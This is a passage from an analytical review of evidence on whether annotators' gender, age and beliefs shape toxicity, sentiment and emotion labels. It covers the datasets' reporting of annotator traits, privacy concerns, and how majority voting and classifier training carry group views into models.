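With baselines, neither gender nor age has a significant effect, but the age gap could still be large. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between women and men runs from −0.16 to +0.13, so a large average difference in either direction is unlikely. For people in their late twenties compared with over-65s, the interval runs from −0.61 to +0.02, which is compatible with no gap and also with one of more than half a point. Pei and Jurgens were therefore too confident about age, though nobody has shown that they were wrong.

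In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues took four datasets of harmful language in English and measured over 300 features of the texts, such as the number of slurs. They then looked for effects of the texts, the annotators and combinations of the two on the labels. Because they tested hundreds of possible effects at once, they used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, and kept only those that remained clearly different from zero.

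Maurer and colleagues retained no annotator trait on its own in their analysis of POPQUORN or of Measuring Hate Speech, a set of social media comments. For D3CODE, whose 4,300 annotators come from 21 countries, they analysed two halves of the annotators separately. The only trait retained in both halves was how much a person cares about protecting others from harm. The fourth dataset, which Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021 from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, was too large to analyse whole, so Maurer and colleagues drew three samples from it. In all three, the factors that mattered were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed.

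Those last two predictors measure nearly the same thing as the toxicity rating. If women more often want a comment removed, and rate it as more toxic for that reason, a model that already includes the wish to remove it will show no remaining effect of gender. The method is also conservative by design, as Maurer and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are good evidence against large, general effects of gender, but weaker evidence against small ones.

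### Particular annotators and particular texts

Several of the effects that survived depend on both an annotator's trait and the kind of text. In POPQUORN, hateful words explained little of the variation in young annotators' ratings across comments, but the older the annotators were, the more such words raised their ratings. An older and a younger annotator might therefore agree on a sneering comment without slurs but disagree on one that uses a slur as a joke.

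Among the most conservative annotators in Measuring Hate Speech, older people gave lower ratings than younger ones, but among the most liberal, older people gave higher ratings. These differences tend to cancel out when averaged over all annotators, so age appears not to matter.

In D3CODE, women seemed to give higher ratings than men to texts with slurs related to prostitution, which mostly target women. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2019 study in which Breitfeller and colleagues had to model the gap between women's and men's ratings to identify subtle slights against women. Both examples suggest that gender matters most when the annotator belongs to the group a text targets. Most toxicity datasets mix such texts with many others.

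These combined effects need cautious interpretation because there are so many candidates. The POPQUORN model alone had 455 possible effects, of which seven were retained. One retained effect in Measuring Hate Speech linked Hindu annotators to misspellings and slang, but it turned out to result from which comments those annotators happened to receive. When Maurer and colleagues compared the two halves of D3CODE's annotators, who had labelled the same texts under the same guidelines, only about half of the retained effects appeared in both. The effect of hateful words on older annotators is plausible, but it is based on 262 people and did not appear in the other datasets.

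### Do polarised labels follow gender?

An average gap can also hide differences that cancel out. If women find one post more toxic than men do and the next post less toxic by the same amount, the average gap is zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore analyse each comment separately, measuring how polarised its ratings are and whether the polarisation disappears within a group.

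The measure is based on a bar chart of the ratings, with one bar for each point on the scale. It is the largest rise from one bar to the next as one moves away from the tallest bar, divided by the tallest bar's height. The bars only get shorter if opinion clusters around a single rating, but they rise again somewhere if there are two camps.

If five women all rate the "sweetheart" remark 5 and five men all rate it 1, the chart has two bars of height five with nothing between them, so polarisation is 5/5 = 1. Polarisation is 0 within each group.

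A small group can be less polarised by chance, so the women should be compared with random groups of the same size. Most random groups of five from these ten people have three members of one gender and two of the other, which gives a polarisation of 2/3. The average over all possible groups of five is 0.58. The women's polarisation of 0 is far below that, so gender accounts for the split. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos make this comparison across all the polarised comments in a dataset to compute a score for each group. They rescale the score so that 0 means the group is no different from a random one.

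They applied the score to four datasets: Sap and colleagues' posts, the Kumar dataset and two versions of DICES, which contains conversations with chatbots. The scores for men and women were significant in Sap and colleagues' data (0.09 and −0.24) and in the larger DICES dataset (0.03 and −0.02). They were not significant in the smaller DICES dataset or in Kumar's, although the paper's discussion counts Kumar's as a third case. The paper's conclusion that gender and race consistently explain polarisation is therefore too strong for gender. Age had different effects in different datasets, and the clearest was a score of 0.06 for the youngest annotators in the larger DICES dataset.

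The signs of the scores are also ambiguous. The published formula gives a negative score to a group whose members agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, but the accompanying explanation says such a group scores positive. This leaves it unclear which gender was more united than a random group and which was less. The significance test is also lenient. It compares a group's score with the average of 100 random groupings, but it would be more relevant to test whether the score falls outside the range those groupings produce. A score of 0.03 could differ significantly from the average and still fall within that range.

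The method explains how the same data could show no general effect of gender, as Maurer and colleagues found, while women and men still split over particular comments, as others found. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found a limit on what existing datasets can show. In the two with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarised however they grouped the annotators, so no trait, recorded or not, could explain the split. They estimate that 20 annotators per comment would be enough for a reasonably stable measurement.

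### How much groups explain

A difference can be real and still account for little of the disagreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide each label into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = c_i + \delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The label $y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ calls text $i$ offensive and 0 if not. It is the sum of three parts: the baseline $c_i$ is the share of a broad pool of people who would call the text offensive, $\delta_{ij}$ is the shift for people with the annotator's demographic profile, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining personal difference, which averages zero. If 40% of all annotators but 50% of those over 60 find the post about Grandma and the till offensive, the label from a 62-year-old who calls it offensive breaks down as 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5, with the personal part the largest.

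Wang and colleagues found that annotators' recorded traits typically explain little of the variation among labels for the same text. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of it in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. These maximums cover every recorded trait, including country in D3CODE, so gender and age may explain less. Annotators overall agreed between 63% and 71% of the time, and two from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

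Reporting group differences as a percentage of variation explained makes them sound smaller than they are. If equal numbers of men and women label a post, and 45% of the men and 55% of the women call it offensive, gender explains 1% of the variation in the labels. With a 25-point gap, it would explain about 6%. Anyone deciding what to do with a post would want to know about a 25-point gap, and perhaps about a 10-point one.

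Wang and colleagues then tested whether knowing an annotator's profile helps to predict their labels. Nine language models, most of them small or no longer current, predicted each annotator's label with and without the profile. The profile made almost no difference for individual labels. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on offensive and inoffensive labels, went from 0.587 to 0.588 when the models also reasoned about the profile. When the researchers averaged the predictions and compared them with the average labels, the squared error fell by 11% for demographic groups and by 33% for all annotators of a text.

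The same information can be nearly useless for one person and valuable for an average because the personal remainders cancel out. If they are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$. When a model predicts the average label of $n$ people, its expected squared error is therefore

$$(\text{error in the predicted share})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

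In the till example, half of the over-60s object, so $\sigma^2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A model that doesn't use age predicts 0.4 for them, which is off by 0.1, while one that accounts for the shift correctly predicts 0.5.

| Prediction for over-60s | One annotator ($n = 1$) | Average of 50 ($n = 50$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores age | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 |
| Uses age | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 |
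| Reduction in error | 4% | 67% |

The shift is 0.1 in both columns. With one annotator, personal variation swamps it, and with 50 it is the main source of error.

This explains the improvement in group averages better than the larger improvement in the overall average, where the shifts of opposite groups should partly cancel. The overall average improved partly because the models tended to overestimate agreement, and profiles reduced that error. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than one person in ten would object. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the 17% found in the real labels. Describing an annotator to a model made its estimates for everyone less extreme, which is useful for building such a system but is not evidence that the groups disagree.

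### From a group to a person

Inferring a person's opinion from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. If 55% of women and 45% of men call a post offensive, guessing "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man will be right 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

Orlikowski and colleagues applied the term to annotation in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They trained models to predict labels using annotators' demographic traits, and returned to the problem with fine-tuned language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Wang and colleagues count both among the studies in which demographic information helped little or made predictions worse. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, models trained specially for the task also did slightly worse on individual labels when given profiles.

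The fallacy affects how people build datasets as well as models. Adding one woman to a panel of five men adds one person's view, and she may agree with the men on most texts anyway. Even a few women are not enough to show what women in general think of a given post. If 45% of one gender and 55% of the other would apply a label to a post, a researcher would need about 390 women and 390 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Pooling many posts makes the task feasible, but the researcher must then decide which posts belong together, and a gap confined to one kind of slur disappears if the pool is too broad.

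Wang and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that groups do not differ just because their members' labels are hard to predict. In the till example, knowing an annotator's age barely helped predict that person's label, yet the over-60s were evenly divided over a post that most other people found harmless.

### What the first premise can claim

When labelling toxicity, women and men probably differ over some slurs and attacks aimed at women, and people of different ages may differ over hateful words. The evidence does not support the broader claim that women are stricter annotators than men. The best estimate of that gap for offensiveness, from POPQUORN, is close to zero. It is still unclear whether older people are stricter in general, because the studies that recorded age had too few people in each age band or analysed age alongside attitudes through which it might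 affect labels.

The evidence that annotators' gender and age change their labels is much weaker for sentiment and emotion than for toxicity. The only significant gender difference in sentiment labels was in the use of the middle of the scale, and a comparison of three women with three men is too small to support any conclusion about emotion labels. Most of the toxicity evidence comes from English texts and annotators in the United States.

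Beliefs probably divide annotators more than gender or age does, at least when they label racist posts. A dataset maker who records only gender and age could balance both and still get labels from people who mostly share one view of free speech.

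## What datasets record about their annotators

To test whether women and men label the same texts differently, researchers need to know the gender of the person who gave each label. POPQUORN and D3CODE include this information, but most toxicity, sentiment and emotion datasets do not, so they cannot be used to test this, however large they are.

### Four degrees of missing demographics

Annotators' age, gender and other traits can be missing to four degrees:

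1. The makers never asked annotators about themselves.
2. They asked but didn't release the answers.
3. They released totals, such as the number of women, without linking them to labels.
4. They released each annotator's traits with that person's labels, but too few members of a group judged each text to show how the group reads it.

When a dataset is published without details about its annotators, outsiders usually can't tell whether its makers never asked for them or collected them but didn't release them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) checked what 1,603 papers reported about annotators, and it doesn't treat a missing detail as proof that nobody collected it. Makers who still have the details could publish a comparison of annotators years later, but if they never asked, they would first have to find the same anonymous crowd-workers again.

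Demographic totals don't show how each group of annotators labeled the data. The 109 crowd-workers for *COBRA Frames* (2023), a dataset about the harm that offensive statements do in different contexts, were 61 men, 46 women and 2 non-binary people. The pool leaned liberal, with 64 liberals and 21 conservatives, but readers can't check whether the liberals answered differently. Demographic data can also be missing because the questions are optional. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), people who had skipped the gender question produced 46.1% of the annotations.

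Even traits linked to labels may be too rare among annotators to use. If 5% of a pool is over 60 and five randomly chosen annotators judge each comment, 23% of comments will get a label from at least one person over 60, and about 2% will get two or more. Researchers can still average over many comments, but they can't tell how older people read a particular one. The Kumar dataset has over 100,000 comments and records ten traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) kept 4,638 of those comments after dropping comments with fewer than four annotators and annotators with fewer than 20 labels.

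Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, sorted datasets by whether users get one combined label, the share of votes, anonymous individual labels, or individual labels with the annotators' traits. The table covers some of their examples, including Founta and colleagues' large collection of abusive tweets and the sentiment data in which women and men used the middle of the scale differently.

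| Dataset | Task | Labels per text | Annotators' age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Attacks, toxicity | About 10 | Linked to labels, but few people per text |
| Wikipedia comments, Kaggle version | Toxicity | Combined label only | Missing from this version |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Varies | Not released |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | Abuse | Combined label only | Totals |
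| Kumar dataset | Toxicity | About 5 | Linked, but few people per text |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness | About 9 | Linked, but few people per text |
| DICES | Chatbot safety | More than 50 | Linked |
| Díaz and colleagues' data | Sentiment | About 4 | Linked, but few people per text |
| GoEmotions | Emotion | 3 or 5 | Not released |

Only DICES has the 20 annotators per text that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos consider enough for a stable measure of polarisation. Even a large pool can have too few people in some groups to analyse. Díaz and colleagues had 1,481 annotators, but only one was non-binary. GoEmotions doesn't record its annotators' traits, which helps to explain why the evidence on gender and emotion labels was limited to three women and three men.

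### Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments

Two of Jigsaw's public datasets have opposite gaps. The older one contains Wikipedia talk-page comments labelled for personal attacks and toxicity, and contributed to early Perspective models. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe how they made the attack labels. Only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier well, so they added 78,126 comments that users wrote around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

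Annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower took a ten-question test, and those who scored below 70% could not continue. Such a test can exclude people who honestly disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones, but this one removed only about 2% of annotators, so it can't have changed the pool much. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

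These early data fill part of the gap in Perspective's documentation. According to the release page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, the toxicity data include some demographic information for each crowd-worker. The released traits include gender, age, education and first language. After criticism that 65% of the annotators were men and that many were not native English speakers, Rob (2017) pointed out in a blog post that anyone could test whether this mattered. With ten randomly assigned annotators per comment, about one comment in eleven would have had at most one annotator who wasn't a man, so comparisons would have to pool many comments.

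Many users never see those traits. Jigsaw also released a version of the data for a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, and TensorFlow offers a copy of that version as *wikipedia toxicity subtypes*. The copy gives each comment only a 0 or 1 for toxicity and for each subtype, according to the majority's answer, so someone who downloads it could easily conclude that nobody had asked the annotators about themselves.

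For Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, Jigsaw released individual annotators' labels under anonymous identifiers. The demographic information it added describes the groups mentioned in the comments rather than the annotators. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, raters marked references to gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and other identities in roughly 250,000 comments for the first release. Jigsaw wanted to measure whether a classifier treats comments differently because they mention a group.

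These labels describe the text, so they can't replace data about the annotators. If the "sweetheart" remark were in Civil Comments, its labels would show that it refers to women, whether ten women or ten men had judged it. A researcher could test whether comments about women get higher toxicity scores than others, but not whether female raters objected more often than male raters.

The best-supported effect of gender on toxicity labels concerns women judging attacks on women, and testing it requires knowing both the raters' genders and which groups the comments mention. Researchers can still label the groups mentioned in the Wikipedia comments, because the texts are public. They can't add the raters' genders to Civil Comments unless Jigsaw kept a record of them.

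### Two annotator pools with identical labels

Suppose two pools of ten people, each with five women and five men, label ten comments. In each pool, four people call every comment toxic and the other six call none toxic. Those four are all women in pool A, but two women and two men in pool B.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who object | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Men who object | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
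| Majority label for every comment | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Average label for every comment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gap between women and men | 80 points | None |

The majority vote overrides most of the women in pool A, and two women and two men in pool B. The aggregated labels are the same, and publishing gender totals wouldn't help because both pools have five women and five men. Anonymous individual labels, like those released for Civil Comments, would show that the same four people always object, but not their gender. The two pools can be distinguished only if annotators' traits are linked to their labels.

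A little algebra gives the range of possible gaps. Let $w$ be the share of women among the annotators, and $p_w$ and $p_m$ the shares of women and men who call a comment toxic. If everyone is either a woman or a man, the average label $s$ is

$$s = w\,p_w + (1-w)\,p_m$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $w = 0.5$, the share of women who object could be anything from 0 to 80%, so the gap could be as large as 80 points in either direction. An aggregated label is least informative about the smallest groups. If a group makes up only a tenth of the pool, as people over 60 do in many projects, the average could be the same whether all of them object or none do. The share among everyone else would be 33% in the first case and 44% in the second.

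Missing annotator traits matter most for disputed comments, because there is much less uncertainty about how each group labeled a comment when annotators nearly agree. If only 2% of a pool with equal numbers of women and men call a comment toxic, at most 4% of the women do.

### How often researchers report age and gender

The newest and broadest audit is by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a smaller, hand-checked set, the model correctly identified whether a paper reported annotators' age and gender 97% of the time.

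| Trait reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Many of these tasks, such as checking translations, give little reason to ask about age. Hate speech researchers record annotators' traits more often. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 33 included annotators' age, 33 included their gender, and 78 included no information on any trait. Only three included political leanings, although beliefs seem to divide annotators more than age or gender does.

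In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a template for recording this information. According to *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022), a full statement explains why the makers chose the texts and describes their language variety, characteristics and origin, and the situation in which people produced them. It lists the demographics of the speakers and the annotators separately, so readers don't mistake the gender balance of the people who wrote the texts for that of the people who labelled them.

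Two years later, *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) used the template to analyse existing datasets, but the publications for some of them contained too little detail to reconstruct a statement. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large immediate improvement in reporting overall, and the earlier upward trend flattened. Reporting of age and gender rose about eightfold or ninefold between the two periods, but from almost nothing. Their data begin in the year of Bender and Friedman's proposal, so they can't show whether data statements caused any of the rise.

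Even a complete data statement usually gives only totals for annotators' traits. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose a paper by Haber and colleagues, who hired 14 people to label online attacks in 15,000 comments, as an example of thorough reporting. Ten of the annotators were women and four were men, but readers can't tell from those totals whether the women labelled differently. Datasets that link annotators' traits to their labels are becoming more common, however. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 survey in which few datasets with individual labels also included annotators' identities, and report that more such data have appeared since.

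When a language model labels the data, there is no annotator age or gender to record. In Schouten, Markov and Vossen's *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages, people labelled just under 3,000 test comments and GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 training comments. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a model as an annotator report its exact version, the prompts and how they checked its answers.

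### Who does crowd work

The annotators whose ages researchers report tend to be young. Those for *COBRA Frames* had an average age of 36. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, half of the annotations from people of known age came from those aged 36 or under. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowd-workers for Google's conversational model *LaMDA* (2022), which its developers said was to be expected given how they had recruited. Haber and colleagues' annotators were all under 40. Gender shows no such consistent pattern. Most of the Wikipedia annotators were men, while most of Haber and colleagues' annotators were women.

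None of these figures gives the number of annotators over 60. The age range for *COBRA Frames* was 18 to 65, which could mean that one person was 65 and everyone else was under 50. The shortage can be avoided, since Pei and Jurgens used quotas to recruit older people for POPQUORN.

Recruitment also influences which groups researchers study. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a toxicity dataset, started from a list of 13 target groups and kept eight, partly because people from those groups were well represented on the recruitment platform Prolific. None of the eight is an age group. Face-image datasets have similarly neglected older people, though as the people pictured rather than as annotators. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) found that 24 of 92 datasets had any information on age, and only five explicitly included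 people over 65.

### Reasons for leaving traits out

Privacy is the best reason not to publish annotators' traits. Someone who has judged 250 comments about race, religion and gender has left a detailed record of their opinions, and they may be identifiable even without their name. Ten age bands, two genders and five levels of education make 100 combinations. POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness annotators would average fewer than three per combination, and some would probably be the only person in theirs. Anyone who knew that a particular person had taken part might then find all of that person's labels.

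The risk of identification is greatest in small teams. ToxiREX had three annotators per language, some of them students, and an appendix lists each one's age band, gender and politics. Reporting only totals offers little protection when there are so few people. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) had five annotators, all researchers aged 26 to 45. The paper gives the genders and academic positions of the pairs who did particular tasks, so a colleague could probably work out who they were.

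Annotators may also change their minds about sharing information. The tables of crowd-workers' backgrounds in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) include the entry "CONSENT_REVOKED", apparently for one person out of about 400. The researchers could leave out that person's answers, but nobody can recall copies of a dataset that others have already downloaded.

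The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation reinforces this caution by putting special restrictions on data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Age and gender fall under only the ordinary rules, which apply if the person is identifiable, so they are easier to publish lawfully than political beliefs.

Another objection is that the usual categories are crude. The survey given to one group of LaMDA's crowd-workers had no non-binary option. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) divides POPQUORN's annotators into men and "non-men", which combines women with non-binary people, although Pei and Jurgens had estimated that non-binary people differed from men much more than women did. Wide age bands protect privacy but are also crude, since "50 and over" groups people in mid-career with people in their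 eighties.

Advocates of recording traits accept much of this. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask for demographic information only "when viable to do so responsibly", and Kunilovskaya and colleagues don't want researchers to collect sensitive data unnecessarily or unsafely. But privacy is a better argument against publishing traits linked to each person's labels than against asking for them. Dataset makers can keep the answers private, do the group comparisons themselves and publish the gaps with margins of error. They can also release counts for each text, such as "four of five women and none of five men", without identifiers that connect one person's labels across texts. If a group has only one member, the count still reveals that person's label, so very small groups would have to be left out or merged.

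Researchers could establish that age and gender explain so little of the variation in labels only because a few datasets record this information about their annotators. Some researchers might now take that result as a reason not to collect it.

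## How annotators' views reach the classifier

Suppose a dataset maker draws on a pool in which 80% of the annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, and gives each text to five of them at random. For a certain kind of joke, 30% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group would answer "toxic". A randomly chosen annotator then gives that answer with probability

$$p = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

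and at least three of the five give it with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.38^k\, 0.62^{5-k} \approx 0.28$$

The majority label matches the smaller group's view on 28% of such jokes, although five annotators from that group alone would have called 84% of them toxic. The group's members account for little of even that 28%. They hold a majority on fewer than 6% of the panels and are absent from a third of them, and five annotators from the larger group alone would have labeled 16% of the jokes toxic by majority vote.

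The table adds a case with a smaller gap between the groups. The last three columns give the share of jokes that a majority of five annotators would label toxic.

| Larger and smaller group answering "toxic" | Larger group only | Mixed panel | Smaller group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 16% | 28% | 84% |
| 45% and 55% | 41% | 44% | 59% |

Most of the gender and age gaps that researchers have found are closer to the one in the second row, or smaller. With gaps of that size, the result depends mainly on which five individuals happen to get the text.

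### When more annotators help

If the dataset maker takes a majority vote, hiring more annotators per text makes the smaller group's view prevail less often. With 25 annotators instead of five, it prevails on 11% of the jokes, and with 101 on fewer than 1%, because a bigger panel reflects the pool's majority more reliably. Enlarging the pool doesn't change this if four in five annotators still come from the same group. With equal numbers from each group, each group's view would prevail half the time.

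Averaging the labels preserves more of the smaller group's view. The expected score for the joke is 0.38, compared with 0.30 without that group. This difference of 0.08 helps the group only if somebody uses the score itself or sets a low cut-off, such as 0.35. An average of five labels also has a typical error of about 0.22, which can hide the difference. With 100 labels, the typical error falls to 0.05 and the difference begins to show.

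Classifiers partly overcome this roughness because they learn from thousands of similar texts. If a classifier can't tell these jokes apart, training on averages teaches it to score each of them about 0.38, and training on majority votes about 0.28. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a classifier trained on the votes flags none of them, even though 28% of the labels reflect the smaller group's view.

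### Whose labels the majority matches

How often this happens in real datasets depends on how much the groups differ. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination", but direct measurements support a weaker claim.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority label in three datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For disgust, one of six emotions they took from GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. The majority label represented annotators most evenly for joy and, to some extent, sadness. In Díaz and colleagues' sentiment data, agreement with the majority was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators. The third dataset, of hate speech, had only 18 annotators.

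Some of the low scores probably come from carelessness and some from chance, especially for sentiment, where the average annotator labelled only 40 texts.

Only the sentiment data allowed a comparison of groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. The gap is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). The published test implies about 2,390 agreement scores, but the dataset had 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, it overstates the significance. Agreement did not differ significantly between women and men, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals. Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't test age, although Díaz and colleagues had collected the data to study age bias.

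A majority vote can also hide why annotators object. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, checked texts against 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and modelled which of them led each annotator to answer "unsafe". In the DICES chatbot conversations, they found that demographic groups differed systematically in which concerns they prioritised, and majority labels would have obscured these differences. Two groups could call the same share of conversations unsafe but object to different ones.

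### Classifiers trained on women's or men's labels

Testing the third premise, that classifiers reproduce the view in their labels, requires an experiment in which only the annotators change. Binns, Veale and colleagues ran one on Jigsaw's Wikipedia toxicity data in *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017). For each comment that both women and men had judged, they drew ten of the men's labels at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same with the women's labels and with a balanced mix. They repeated the draws to make ten training sets of each type, then trained a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs on each set.

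The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers detected. What counts as toxic depends on whether men or women labelled the test comments.

| Training labels | Toxic according to men | Toxic according to women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 42% |
| Women's | 47% | 43% |

Classifiers trained on men's labels and those trained on women's both did four points better when tested on men's labels than on women's. Switching from men's to women's training labels made only one point of difference. If the classifiers had learned the views of the annotators who labelled their training data, each should have done best on labels from annotators of the same gender.

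Women's labels were harder to predict than men's, regardless of whose labels the classifier was trained on. One reason is that women agreed less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 compared with 0.494 among men. Another is that only 28.6% of the annotators were women, while 55.6% were men, so a comment with ten judgments had about three from women and six from men. Ten draws from three people mostly repeat the same opinions. An average over three people also has twice the sampling variance of an average over six, and a classifier cannot predict this random variation.

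Exclusion therefore contributed to the result because there were too few women annotators to give a reliable record of women's opinions, not because the classifiers learned a male view of toxicity. Even a perfect classifier would have seemed to serve women worse. It's also unclear whether the men had a distinct view for the classifiers to learn, since the women rated comments only 0.043 points less toxic on a five-point scale.

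In Binns and colleagues' results, both types of classifier missed more of the comments that women found toxic than of those that men found toxic, but left alone a similar share of the comments that each gender found harmless. Binns and colleagues nevertheless describe the classifiers as unfair to women because they wrongly flag more comments that women found harmless. Classifiers trained on mixed labels detected the largest share of toxic comments in every test, perhaps because their labels came from more people.

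### Age, first language and education

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, removed the imbalance in numbers between groups. They used only Wikipedia comments that at least six people from each group had labelled for personal attacks. For each pair of groups, they trained 20 small language models on one group's labels and 20 on the other's, using the same comments for all 40.

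The table gives the average F1 scores (1 is a perfect match). The last column, calculated from the other four, shows how much better classifiers predicted labels from the group whose labels they were trained on than labels from the other group.

| Groups A and B | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
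| Men, women | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.004 |
| Native English speakers, others | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.007 |
| Under 30, over 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.016 |
| High school or less, more education | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.008 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues found no significant difference between classifiers trained on men's and women's labels (p = 0.83). The advantage from testing a classifier on labels from the same group it was trained on was largest for age, at 1.6 points. This small effect is some of the most direct evidence that classifiers pick up a particular group's view.

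Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted even non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on the non-native speakers' own labels. The same was true of annotators with no more than a high school education, whose labels produced classifiers that caught more attacks in every test. A group's labels can thus change a classifier without making it work better for that group than for others.

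All the classifiers missed more of the attacks that annotators over 30 had identified than of those that younger annotators had identified. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that the over-30s' test set contained harder examples. But both age groups had judged the same comments, so the extra difficulty must come from which comments the over-30s called attacks.

The differences for age, first language and education had p-values of 0.001 or far lower, but the test treated 20 retrained classifiers as independent evidence even though they all learned from the same few thousand comments. For first language, the test set had only 509 comments. The low p-values show that retraining gives similar results each time, but they are much weaker evidence that the results would be similar with other comments or other annotators.

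### New annotators for an old sentiment test

In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) kept the classifiers fixed and varied which annotators supplied the test labels. They took 500 short YouTube clips of people talking from MOSEI, a widely used sentiment dataset, and presented each one as text, as silent video, as sound, and as all three together. The final data came from 886 crowd-workers in the United States, who each rated 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), giving about 15 ratings per item. The researchers told annotators to rate the speaker's attitude rather than give their own opinion.

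Ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of the annotator's age, with a standard error of 0.0013, so a 60-year-old would rate a clip 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old. The effect of gender was only just significant, at 0.066 points with a standard error of 0.032. Neither effect varied significantly with the form of the clip, including text alone.

Ding and colleagues then tested three sentiment models trained on MOSEI's original labels. They divided the new annotators into 16 groups by age and gender, and searched for the group weightings that put the new labels closest to and furthest from the original ones. The table shows how often the models correctly told positive from negative under these two weightings and a third that matched the US population.

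| Model | Closest weighting | US population | Furthest weighting | Closest minus furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% | 4.9 points |
| MAG-BERT | 75.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% | 4.1 points |
| MAG-XLNet | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 3.7 points |

The paper's headline claim that changing the annotators can alter accuracy by more than 4.5% holds for one of its three models, where the change amounts to about 25 clips. Weighting the annotators to reflect the US population lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with the closest match.

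Much of the 4.9-point gap could be noise. Ding and colleagues published no confidence intervals for the accuracies, and with 500 clips, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of almost four points either way. Comparing two sets of labels for the same clips is more precise, because most clips count as right under both sets or wrong under both. The choice of clips alone may therefore not explain the whole gap.

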